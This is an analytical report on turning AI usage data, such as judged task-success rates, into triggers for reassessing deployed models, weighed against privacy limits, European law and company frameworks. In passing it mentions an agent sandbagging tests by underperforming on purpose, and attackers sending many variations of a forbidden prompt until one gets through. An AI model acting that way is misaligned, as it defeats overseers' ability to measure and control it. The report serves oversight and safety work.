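| Success on the hardest internal tasks has doubled | End of December 2025 | 28 before |
| Anthropic publishes the doubling | 18 February 2026 | 21 before |
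| Success on open-ended tasks reaches 76% | May 2026 | 6 to 11 before |
| Public risk report puts the speed-up below two | August 2026 | 2 to 7 after |
| Anthropic publishes the research index | 17 September 2026 | 9 after |
| METR publishes its assessment and review | 5 November 2026 | 16 after |
| Anthropic says it has met the threshold | 10 November 2026 | 17 after |

Going by these dates, the success figures came first by a wide margin. A developer that began a 12-week response at the end of December would have finished in late March, 16 weeks before 15 July. One that waited for the 76% figure in May would have finished after 15 July.

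But a reassessment finished in March would have tested only the models available then, and if they had passed, the developer would have needed to test again before July. An early signal is therefore most useful if it leads to more frequent testing for a while rather than one extra test.

The comparison also benefits from hindsight. Nobody had announced in August 2025 that a doubling of success on hard tasks would count as a warning. A plateau could have followed, and the doubling would then look like a false alarm.

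The usage data gave no advance warning of the change in pace. METR's main estimate dates that change to October 2025, in the middle of the period when internal success was doubling. The pace and the success rate rose together, as they should if better models caused both. Usage data could still have helped in practice, because a change in success rate is visible within weeks, while a change in pace becomes clear only after several more models have come out.

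According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic was already monitoring internally for signs of acceleration, and its February 2026 risk report relied partly on this unpublished monitoring. In May, METR (2026) criticized the report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research, and wrote that a staff survey the report cited provided little evidence about the level of risk. So a developer can have an early signal and still miss its importance if its threshold describes a more extreme event than the one under way.

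### What the usage data left unsettled

Higher success on research tasks doesn't reveal how much faster research is going. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic itself considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. If writing code had been half of the work and became eight times as fast, while the other half stayed the same, the whole job would go

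1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) = 1.8 times as fast

Staff impressions are no better a guide. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let people produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, the average speed-up reported in informal Slack polls was about 12 times. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and its own estimate of the speed-up in the pace of model improvement was only about two times.

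The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain, especially for the months when the usage signal first appeared. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident only that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A developer that retested in response to the December figures might therefore have been right to do so, but partly for the wrong reason.

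The figures also did not show how far the progress extends. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which makes it hard to apply to messier work. The high success rate that Anthropic reports for Claude on open-ended problems suggests that the gains do extend to such work. But people had already decided those problems were worth solving before giving them to Claude, and Anthropic says Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals.

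Even with all this evidence, informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought it looked as if the company already had, while Anthropic's filing relied on expected progress. Either view is a sufficient reason to test again, so the disagreement matters more for deciding which safeguards a company needs immediately than for deciding whether to reassess.

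### A misuse campaign found after the harm

Monitoring individual accounts for misuse can reveal a hazardous ability after someone has already used it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. It had noticed suspicious activity in September, investigated, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. By then the attackers had already broken into a small number of their targets.

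Here the ability came first, then the harmful use, and only then the detection, so the lead time was negative. Success rates would not have helped much, because a few accounts barely affect a product-wide average. Account monitoring stopped the attacker, as it is designed to do, but it can reveal a new capability only after somebody has used that capability to do harm.

Discovering such a campaign is much less ambiguous than seeing a success rate rise. The discovery showed that the system could contribute to a real attack, whether or not users had become more skilled or tasks easier. That is enough to justify an immediate reassessment, without first spending four weeks checking other explanations. But finding no campaign doesn't show that the system lacks this ability, because the developer may have failed to detect one.

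A developer that finds a hazardous ability in its system can test saved older versions on comparable tasks, in isolation, to learn roughly when the ability first appeared. It can then check whether success at ordinary security work rose before that date, and how many weeks before. Anthropic's internal figures can't be used to measure this lead time, because nobody knows when, or even whether, its models crossed the threshold for hazardous ability.

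## What privacy limits leave visible

Anthropic could track its own staff's success rates closely because it controls both their tools and the records those tools produce. It sees much less of what its customers do. The fifth premise, that privacy limits leave the signal visible, depends on how customers reach the system, how long the developer may keep their data, and how much detail its privacy tools remove.

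### What a developer sees in each kind of deployment

A developer can follow a task from beginning to end in its own product, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. Agents that customers build on the API are harder to follow, because their software sends a separate request for each step. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link these requests into sessions.

If a customer's agent repairs a program in 60 steps, the work would appear as one task with one outcome in Claude Code, but as 60 separate requests through the API. A late request usually contains the history of the work so far, so a model judge could identify what the agent was attempting. The judge couldn't determine whether the repair worked after the last reply, and if the agent started over, the retry would look like a new task. When Anthropic studied agents on its API, it rated 998,481 individual actions and didn't try to reconstruct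 whole tasks. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades it saw were real or simulated.

| Deployment | What the developer can analyse | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Its own product | Whole sessions, linked over time | What users do with the result elsewhere |
| Its API | Separate requests and replies | Which requests form one task, and how the task ended |
| Another company's cloud | Depends on the contract and on who holds the data | Often the stored text itself |
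| No-retention contract | Each request while the system processes it | Patterns across requests, unless a special system looks for them |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing, unless users report back | All use and all later training |

Which company holds the retained data depends on the service a customer uses, even within one company's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic handles the data when customers use Anthropic's own platform on Amazon's cloud, but the data stays with Amazon when they use Amazon's Bedrock service.

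Developers can see the least when users download a model's weights. Anyone can then train the model further or attach a memory store on a private computer, so the developer can't rely on a trigger based on telemetry. Before release, the developer has to estimate how much further training and memory could add to the model's capabilities.

### How long the data last

Developers now set special data retention terms for their most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. To use them, customers must normally let Anthropic or their cloud provider keep prompts and replies for at least 30 days. The rule took effect in June 2026 and applies on every platform. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden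 prompt until one works.

As an exception, eligible businesses can for now use the Fable models with zero data retention, which means Anthropic doesn't store their prompts or the models' replies after responding. Anthropic intends to replace this arrangement with a new system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud.

OpenAI also keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, and lets approved customers choose zero retention. It reserves the right to withdraw that option from a customer for specific models, after written notice. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that human reviewers cannot access. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep the content that its classifiers flag and let people review it.

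A thirty-day retention period is long enough to look for an attack but short for measuring growth in capability. An operator can calculate a success rate each month and keep the number after the transcripts are deleted. But it can't rescore January's sessions in June with a better judge, so it has to compare the old and new judges before the transcripts are deleted.

### How Clio groups conversations

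Even where a developer holds the text, its analysts may see only summaries. Anthropic's tool for this is Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and records attributes such as its topic and language. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Another model converts each topic description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
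3. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A final model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private. Clio arranges the rest in a hierarchy for analysts to explore.

An operator could make judged success one of Clio's attributes and compare groups' success rates from month to month. This would be cheap, since a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also sorts common topics well. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it identified the right high-level category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

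Privacy thresholds can hide rare activity. Anthropic says its thresholds require each finding to represent a "meaningful diversity of users". Suppose the minimum is 50 accounts, and a coding agent gains a new ability that only 12 accounts use. If Clio puts their conversations in a separate group, it discards the group, and analysts never see the ability, even if it works every time. If Clio instead merges them into a large group such as "debugging network software", they make up only a tiny part of that group's average.

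The ability may become visible later if more people use it. If the number of accounts doubles every eight weeks, it passes 50 after about 16 weeks, which is longer than the 12-week response in the earlier example. Sampling lengthens the delay. If the operator analyses one conversation in ten and each account has one relevant conversation, about 500 accounts must use the ability before 50 appear in the sample.

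The minimums are a policy choice, though, and Anthropic drops them when it uses Clio for safety work. A few authorised staff can then see small groups and trace them to individual accounts. In October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio this way to look for unforeseen risks after it released a model that could operate a computer. A developer could count a search for new hazardous abilities as safety work too, and its staff might then find the 12 accounts.

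That would remove much of the problem for data the developer holds, but not for accounts with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic excludes some of these accounts even from safety runs. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is poorly suited to finding rare behaviour and can't prove that something is absent.

### How differential privacy hides a small count

Clio relies on models following instructions, which is not a mathematical guarantee, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that layers of such protections can fail. Differential privacy does give a guarantee. It limits how much one account can affect what analysts see, by adding random noise to each result. For every possible set of results,

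chance with the account's data ≤ e^ε × chance without it

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so including one account can't make any result more than about 11% likelier.

Suppose an operator wants to publish how many accounts used a new ability. Each account changes the count by at most one, so the operator can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is highest at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The standard deviation of the noise is

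√2 ÷ ε

which is about 14 when ε is 0.1. The noise is typically as large as the 12 accounts themselves, so the published number might be 27 or −5.

To keep the false alarm rate at 1% when nobody uses the ability, an operator has to ignore any count below the level in the third column.

| ε | Standard deviation of noise | Count needed for an alarm | Chance that 12 accounts set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
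| 0.1 | 14 | 39 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 13 | 37% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4 | Over 99% |

A single count at ε = 1 would therefore reveal the 12 accounts. But a trigger needs repeated counts, and their ε values add up. If the operator wants a total of ε = 1 for a year of weekly counts, each count gets an ε of about 0.02, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 74.

Finding abilities that nobody thought to count is harder still, because the name of a new category could itself reveal something about the few people in it. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, therefore show a category discovered in the data only if its noisy count exceeds

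1 + σ × z

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z depends on how small a chance of failure the guarantee allows. If σ is 10 and that chance is one in a million, z is about 4.75 and the threshold is about 49. Dividing the same privacy allowance among four attributes, such as topic, language, task length and outcome, doubles σ and raises the threshold to about 96.

Chen and colleagues partly get around this by having a model suggest further categories from general knowledge. An operator could similarly list hazardous skills in advance. A category chosen before anyone looks at the data reveals nothing about users, so the operator can always publish its noisy count. The list doesn't help with skills the operator didn't anticipate.

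### What Google's system loses

Google researchers built *Urania*, a differentially private counterpart to Clio (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It adds noise when choosing the centres of the groups of conversations, counting the conversations in each group and counting keywords. A model then writes each group's summary from the keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The test used a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in the private summaries. The total ε in the table is the sum for all steps, including keyword selection.

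| Total ε | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of topic groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest, ε = 5, which is still a far weaker guarantee than the 0.1 in the worked example. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. At the strictest setting, a model judge still preferred the private summary of a conversation 64% of the time, so an analyst could read clear, sensible summaries without realising how many topics were missing.

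Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. It produced about 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04, a far stricter privacy limit than any in the earlier test.

Random sampling helps explain how. If each conversation has a probability q of entering the analysis, a guarantee of ε on the sample becomes a stronger one for all the traffic:

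ε for all traffic = ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

With a 1% sample, an analysis at ε = 1.6 has an overall ε of about 0.04. This strengthens privacy, but the sample leaves out most rare activity. If 12 accounts had 25 relevant conversations each, only about three of the 300 would be in the sample. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also removed every group with fewer than 50 conversations.

Common behaviour remained visible, including one kind of retry. In the groups about social media images, people started again with nearly the same prompt about twice as often as they asked for a simple change. An operator could track that ratio over time without reading any prompts. So differential privacy can preserve broad usage signals, at least at Google's scale.

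Both Google studies guarantee privacy for each conversation, which is weaker than guaranteeing it for each person. For someone with 50 conversations in the traffic, the guarantee is 50 times as loose, so ε = 0.04 becomes ε = 2. Protecting whole accounts would require more noise, which would make small groups even harder to see.

### Growth inside one customer's memory

How much these limits matter depends on where the system stores what it learns. Cursor trains a single set of weights on everyone's use, so any gain reaches all customers and the company can measure it on its own account. If an agent instead stores what it learns in a customer's private memory, it may become far more capable than other customers' agents, and the company can't measure that gain on its own account.

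Suppose a security firm's agent saves its working methods, and its success at writing exploits rises from 20% to 70%. Across a thousand customers, that gain barely changes the average. Clio discards a group that contains one account. Differential privacy rules out detection by design, because its definition implies that

chance of a correct alarm ≤ e^ε × chance of a false alarm

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of noticing this customer's growth is at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1 and 2.7% at ε = 1. No analysis can do better, because detecting one customer's growth more reliably would violate that customer's privacy guarantee.

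Customers whose agents learn the most sensitive skills may also be the most likely to insist on keeping the data themselves. OpenAI can store an agent's state on its servers until the customer deletes it, but that service isn't eligible for zero retention. A customer with a zero-retention contract can keep the agent's notes on its own computers and send the relevant ones with each request. OpenAI would then process the notes without keeping them, and couldn't later rerun a task with the memory cleared.

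### Ways to measure without collecting transcripts

The least intrusive approach is to use only metadata, such as the number of requests, their length, the time they take and the errors they return. Some metadata remains available even under a zero-retention contract. Anthropic, for example, lets the owner of a company's account turn on Claude Code usage metrics for the company's administrators, and zero retention doesn't apply to these metrics. Metadata can show that a customer's agent now makes 25 requests on a job where it used to make 40, but not whether the agent learned a shortcut or started giving up sooner.

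A second approach is to measure on the customer's side and send back only the result. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system of this kind, which Anthropic said it would introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Customers will be able to keep the logs in their own cloud under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated checks will examine a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, and any warnings will go to the customer's staff.

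OpenAI's version gives the developer a little more information. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

Both systems look for misuse, and neither company describes using them to measure task success. But similar software could run a model judge over the customer's sessions and return one monthly success rate for long programming tasks. With permission, it could also repeat some finished tasks with the agent's memory cleared. This is the most promising way to detect growth in a private store, because the measurement happens where the memory is. The customer controls the logs, though, so a firm that benefits from its agent's new ability could decline to take part, and a malicious one could falsify the result.

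Developers can also ask users to volunteer their data. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave METR grouped summaries of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. The sample included conversations from before and after a model release, so METR could compare usage. It excluded business and API customers, who may well have the most specialised agents.

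A panel of volunteers can miss a rare ability because nobody who uses that ability joined. If 2% of accounts take part at random, the panel has a 22% chance of including at least one of the 12 accounts that use the new ability. If 10% take part, the chance is 72%. Real volunteers are not a random sample, and people doing secret work will seldom join.

Synthetic test accounts use no customer data. The operator invents a user, gives the system several months of simulated work, and then tests that account on a fixed set of tasks. This can show how much the learning mechanism adds to task success. The operator can deliberately simulate a security firm or a biology laboratory, but the account learns only from the work the operator thought to include.

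| Method | Growth shared by all users | Growth in one customer's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Weak signs, with many possible causes | Weak signs, if the developer may examine that customer |
| Measurement on the customer's side | Yes, if enough customers take part | Yes, if that customer takes part honestly |
| Consenting panel | Yes | Only for members |
| Synthetic test accounts | Yes | No, but they can show what similar work might teach |

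An operator would do best to combine these methods. Synthetic accounts can show which kinds of work produce worrying growth, and the operator can then ask customers who do that work to run measurements on their side. The operator could also require those measurements from customers who want persistent memory for high-risk work, much as Anthropic required data retention for use of its strongest models.

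### Reusing personal data under European law

Transcripts often contain names, email addresses and details of people's lives, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to many of them. It doesn't cover truly anonymous statistics, but a company that analyzes transcripts to produce such statistics is still processing personal data, even if only a model reads the transcripts.

The GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for stated purposes and not to reuse it in incompatible ways. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the company has to consider how closely it relates to the original one, what users would expect, how sensitive the data are, what the consequences might be and which safeguards apply. The law treats statistical work more favourably if it has suitable safeguards. A monthly success rate for millions of users fits the description of statistical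 work fairly well, but tracing a new ability to 12 accounts and reading their sessions does not, because the results concern particular people.

The company also needs a legal basis for the processing. It would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which requires that the interest be real, that the processing be necessary to pursue it, and that the processing not unfairly override users' rights. Preventing severe harm is a strong interest. Necessity is harder to show, since a regulator could ask why synthetic accounts or measurement on the customer's side wouldn't have been enough. Many chats also contain health information or other specially protected data, and processing that data requires a further exception, such as explicit consent.

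A developer usually handles data from its business customers' users as a processor, meaning that it acts on the customers' instructions. If it uses the same data to track its own system's capabilities, it is itself responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis and a contract that allows it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which strengthens the case for monitoring. But the Act leaves the GDPR in force and gives no general permission to reuse transcripts. A developer is safest if it names capability monitoring as a purpose in its contracts and privacy notices before it collects the data.

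## Turning usage signals into a trigger for reassessment

A trigger commits a developer to a response before anyone knows the results of monitoring. Naming capability monitoring in a contract only lets the developer look for growth, without obliging it to act on what it finds. Some laws and company policies already specify when developers must reassess a released model, and a usage trigger could build on them.

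### What current rules require

Monitoring for capability growth means looking for new or stronger abilities, whether or not anyone has misused them. It differs from monitoring for incidents, which means looking for harm or near misses, such as an attack that someone carried out with the model.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers of the most capable models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories gather information about a model's capabilities after release, for example through user feedback, bug bounties or privacy-preserving analysis of logs. They also run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they define themselves, based on measures such as time, computing power or user access. Depending on the results of the tests and monitoring, and on any incidents, they may then carry out a full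 risk assessment.

A signatory must also update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. One such ground is a material change in capabilities, perhaps from further training or new tools. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but can skip this if a model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed.

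The Code requires each report to list the foreseeable conditions in which the case for accepting the risks would fail. The Code's measures contain no usage figure, but a developer could include a usage trigger as one of these conditions. If it were met, the developer would have to update the report and carry out the full assessment behind it.

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, puts more weight on incidents. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they face civil penalties for violations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, developers must publish a report before they deploy a new or "substantially modified" model. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from their own internal use. Among other things, the framework must cover how the developer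 identifies and responds to critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, 2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

None of these Californian duties depends on a usage figure. It is also unclear whether a system that improves by saving notes ever counts as substantially modified, since nobody deploys a new version of it.

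Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to publishing a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Anthropic adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. One of the policy's thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily. Heavy reliance partly depends on usage, but the policy doesn't define it numerically. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents.

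OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. Every six months it decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities haven't materially changed.

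Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a staged design. After a round of post-training, the company checks whether the new version is materially more capable, partly with general benchmarks. It may then run light versions of its hazard tests before deciding whether a full assessment is necessary. It also sets alert thresholds to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. But this process starts when a training run ends, so a system that learns only by saving notes would never trigger it.

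| Rule | Monitoring after release | What prompts a new assessment or report | Usage figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Incidents and capabilities | Material change, serious incident, or six months for top models | None |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly incidents | New or substantially modified model | None |
| Anthropic | Mainly misuse | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | None |
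| OpenAI | Incidents, misuse and changes in risk | Updated model, or reason to think its risks have changed | None |
| Google DeepMind | Incidents, and capabilities where appropriate | Material gain in a new version | None |

Most of these rules are organised around releases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says even the EU Code's risk process is meant for major deployment decisions, such as a launch or a significant update. A system that keeps learning after deployment can change a lot without any such decision. The Code and OpenAI's framework would cover that change in principle, but neither specifies how large it has to be or how to detect it.

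### The parts of a complete trigger

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that saves notes on its work, and fully assesses the agent every 26 weeks. A complete trigger for reassessment might look like this.

| Part | Rule for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Signal | Success rate on programming tasks, as rated by a model judge |
| Baseline | The first two weeks after the last full assessment |
| Adjustment for mix | Recalculate the rate with the baseline's shares of easy and hard tasks |
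| Size of change | At least 3 points above the baseline |
| Persistence | Two consecutive two-week periods |
| Deadline | Short tests within two weeks, and any full reassessment within four more |
| Responsible person | The head of risk, who has no product or research duties |
| Action | Run short tests, then reassess fully if they confirm growth or are inconclusive |

The baseline has to stay fixed until the next full reassessment. If the company compared each period only with the one before, a system that gained one point every two weeks would never set off the trigger, even after gaining 13 points in half a year. With a fixed baseline, the same system would set it off at the end of the fourth period.

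Requiring the rise to last for two periods filters out brief disturbances, such as a holiday week. Suppose these disturbances are independent and move the adjusted rate with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A steady system then has about a 2% chance of exceeding the 3-point threshold in any one period, and a 45% chance of doing so at least once in a year. The chance that it does so in two consecutive periods at some point in the year is only about 1%. But the two-period requirement doesn't filter out lasting errors, such as a judge that has become more lenient, so the company also has to keep checking the judge.

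The deadline for reassessment should be a specific length of time. The European Commission's Code gives signatories between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type, but allows "a reasonable amount of time" to update a report when a model's capabilities change. The looser wording is understandable because testing takes longer than reporting, but a developer under commercial pressure could interpret it to mean months.

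The Code has a better way to choose the responsible person. It suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. A head of product has a reason to explain away a rise in task success that could lead to restrictions on the product.

The trigger also needs a default in case nobody acts. If the company misses a deadline, the agent could stop saving new notes and keep only those from before the alarm. A company that trains on its users' work could pause its weight updates. Customers would still have a working product, but it would stop improving, so the product team would have a reason to finish the tests on time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* already argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

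### Short tests before a full reassessment

The short tests measure hazardous abilities directly. The company runs the same few hundred automated tasks in hacking, biology and AI research on both the current agent, with its notes, and a copy saved from the last full assessment. It switches off refusals and filters for both and runs them in an isolated environment. This is quicker than first working out why ordinary success rose, and it is more important to know whether hazardous abilities have grown.

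The tests should also include ordinary programming tasks like those on which success rose. If the agent does no better on these than the old copy, the testers have failed to reproduce what users are seeing. They may have loaded the wrong notes or left out a tool, or the rise may have come from the users. The agent could also be sandbagging, which means doing worse on purpose because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging as a research concern. The company should treat the result as inconclusive until it knows which explanation is right.

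Suppose the company decides in advance that a 10-point gain on the hazardous tasks would matter. The table shows three possible results, with approximate 95% confidence intervals for the gain.

| Tasks per version | Old copy | Current agent | Gain in points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | 31% | 11 (5 to 17) | Reassess fully, because the agent has improved |
| 100 | 20% | 22% | 2 (−9 to 13) | Reassess fully, because a 10-point gain is still possible |
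| 400 | 20% | 22% | 2 (−4 to 8) | Record the result and keep to the schedule |

Requiring a full reassessment after an inconclusive test gives the company a reason to run a good test, since a small one is more likely to be inconclusive. If an inconclusive result instead exempted the company, it could avoid every full reassessment by running tests too small to find anything. OpenAI already does something similar, treating some models as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

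The 10-point figure should depend on how close the system was to a hazardous level at its last assessment. For an agent that only narrowly passed, even a 3-point gain could matter, and the short tests would need many more tasks to rule out a gain that small.

After a negative result, the company shouldn't reset the baseline, because a short test is weaker evidence than a full assessment. It could instead require new short tests only if the adjusted rate rises another 3 points, to 6 above the original baseline, so that the same rise doesn't set off an alarm every two weeks.

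OpenAI went through a similar sequence with Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The case shows that a company can move from a warning to a firmer conclusion within weeks. But customers weren't using Astra yet, so the case doesn't show that usage data could have started the process.

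### The decision with and without adjustment

The coding agent's figures below come from the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, compressed into 12 weeks. The adjusted column gives the standardised success rate.

| Period | Share of hard tasks | Overall success | Change | Adjusted success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 (baseline) | 20% | 80% | | 80% | |
| Weeks 9–10 | 40% | 75.7% | −4.3 | 83.6% | +3.6 |
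| Weeks 11–12 | 50% | 73.5% | −6.5 | 84.6% | +4.6 |

Without the adjustment, the trigger wouldn't fire, because overall success falls. Staff might even conclude that the notes were making the agent worse. The company would begin the next full assessment in week 26, as scheduled, and finish it in week 30.

With the adjustment, the rate is more than 3 points above the baseline in both periods, so the trigger fires at the end of week 12. The company finishes the short tests by week 14. If the tests confirm growth or are inconclusive, the company completes the full reassessment by week 18, 12 weeks earlier than without the adjustment.

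If the agent has learned only the conventions of its customers' code, its performance on the hazardous tasks should change little. The company would then have spent two weeks on tests and could keep the full assessment scheduled for week 26.

### Why a flat signal should never delay a test

A rise in the usage signal can bring a scheduled test forward, but a flat or falling signal should never postpone one. This rule should hold even if a company argues that six months without a rise should let it skip a test.

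A flat signal is weak evidence, because filters, privacy limits and users' choice of tasks can all hide growth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system's hazardous ability has grown materially since its last test. If it has, the signal rises half the time, and if it hasn't, the signal rises 10% of the time. Then

chance of growth after a rise = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 56%

chance of growth after no rise = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 12%

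The rise in task success makes it nearly three times as likely as before that capability has grown, which is a good reason to test. If task success stays flat, the chance falls only from 20% to 12%, and few people would skip a safety test because of that.

A misleading flat signal can also do more harm than a misleading rise. It could leave a hazardous system without new safeguards for another six months, whereas a misleading rise usually leads only to a round of short tests.

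Both the EU Code and OpenAI's framework currently let a developer skip a six-monthly update if capabilities haven't changed, but neither specifies what evidence would show this. A developer could make a reasonable-sounding case from flat usage figures. Under an asymmetric rule, it could claim the exemption only if new tests supported it.

An early full reassessment can reasonably restart the 26-week clock, because it covers everything the scheduled one would have. A short test shouldn't restart it, even if the result is reassuring, because a company could then put off full assessments indefinitely by passing a short test every few months.

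### Choosing convenient measures

Developers would write their own triggers, and a full reassessment can be slow and expensive and may lose them a product, so they have a reason to choose measures that seldom rise. For example, a company could set its trigger at a 3-point rise in success on five-minute tasks that already succeed 96% of the time. That trigger could miss a doubling of the system's time horizon, yet the company could truthfully say that it was monitoring capability. It could also weight the success rate toward easy tasks or switch to a stricter judge.

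This is a serious problem, and the existing frameworks already give the companies a lot of discretion. A commentary on one of them, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Usage triggers written the same way would share this weakness.

Some requirements would make it harder to choose a convenient measure. The signal should include tasks that the system often fails at baseline, perhaps those with success rates between 20% and 80%, so that the rate has room to rise. The trigger should also use several signals, such as the adjusted success rate, the length of the tasks the system completes alone and success at authorised security work. Any one of these should be enough to start the short tests, and user reports could start them too.

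The company can also use its usage records and test results for earlier models to check whether the trigger would have fired when those models were known to have improved. A rule that misses most of those improvements isn't fit for use. Another check is to quietly give a small random group of users a stronger model that has already passed its safety tests, and show the staff who run the trigger only that group's figures. If the trigger doesn't fire, it isn't sensitive enough.

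### When alarms become routine

More signals also mean more false alarms, and people who have dealt with many false alarms may not take the next alarm seriously. With ten independent signals and the same random disturbances as before, a rule based on single periods would almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. If the rise has to last for two periods, the chance falls to about 12%. Real triggers would produce false alarms more often than this, because new customers and product changes can shift a signal for months.

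Running the short tests first reduces the total time spent on testing. Suppose a company has ten alarms in a year, of which one turns out to be real growth and two are inconclusive, and only those three lead to a full reassessment. If the short tests take one week per alarm and a full reassessment takes four, the company spends 22 weeks on testing, compared with 40 if it fully reassessed after every alarm.

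Testing too often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's policy originally required the company to test its models every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed and lower-quality attempts to draw out what a model could do (Anthropic, 2026). This is a good argument against having a very sensitive trigger lead straight to a full reassessment, but it applies much less to short automated tests, which need little new work each time.

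The responsible person should close every alarm with a short written explanation that includes the test results. If most alarms in a year turn out not to reflect growing capability, the company can reasonably raise the threshold or improve the adjustment, but it should first rerun the check against past models to see what the new rule would miss. Ignoring alarms has the same effect as raising the threshold without that check.

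### Outside access and publication

The EU Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safety measures. It doesn't require signatories to share usage logs. An evaluator could therefore repeat the short tests, but couldn't tell whether the usage data should have triggered a reassessment.

Evaluators don't need transcripts to check whether the threshold has been met. For each period, the company could give them the number of tasks and successes in each category, the judge's measured error rates, and a list of changes to the judge, the filters and the categories. They could then recalculate the adjusted rate themselves. To check that the company reported the counts honestly, they could also rate a random sample of sessions from users who had consented. If the evaluators disagreed with the company about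 whether the threshold had been met, they should be able to require the short tests.

Publishing the rule in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that a rise was unimportant. In California, a developer that put a numerical trigger in its framework and then ignored it would also be taking a legal risk, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). That risk may lead a cautious developer to leave the number out and promise only to monitor "as appropriate". Regulators could prevent this by requiring every developer of a learning system to state a number, even if each chooses its own.

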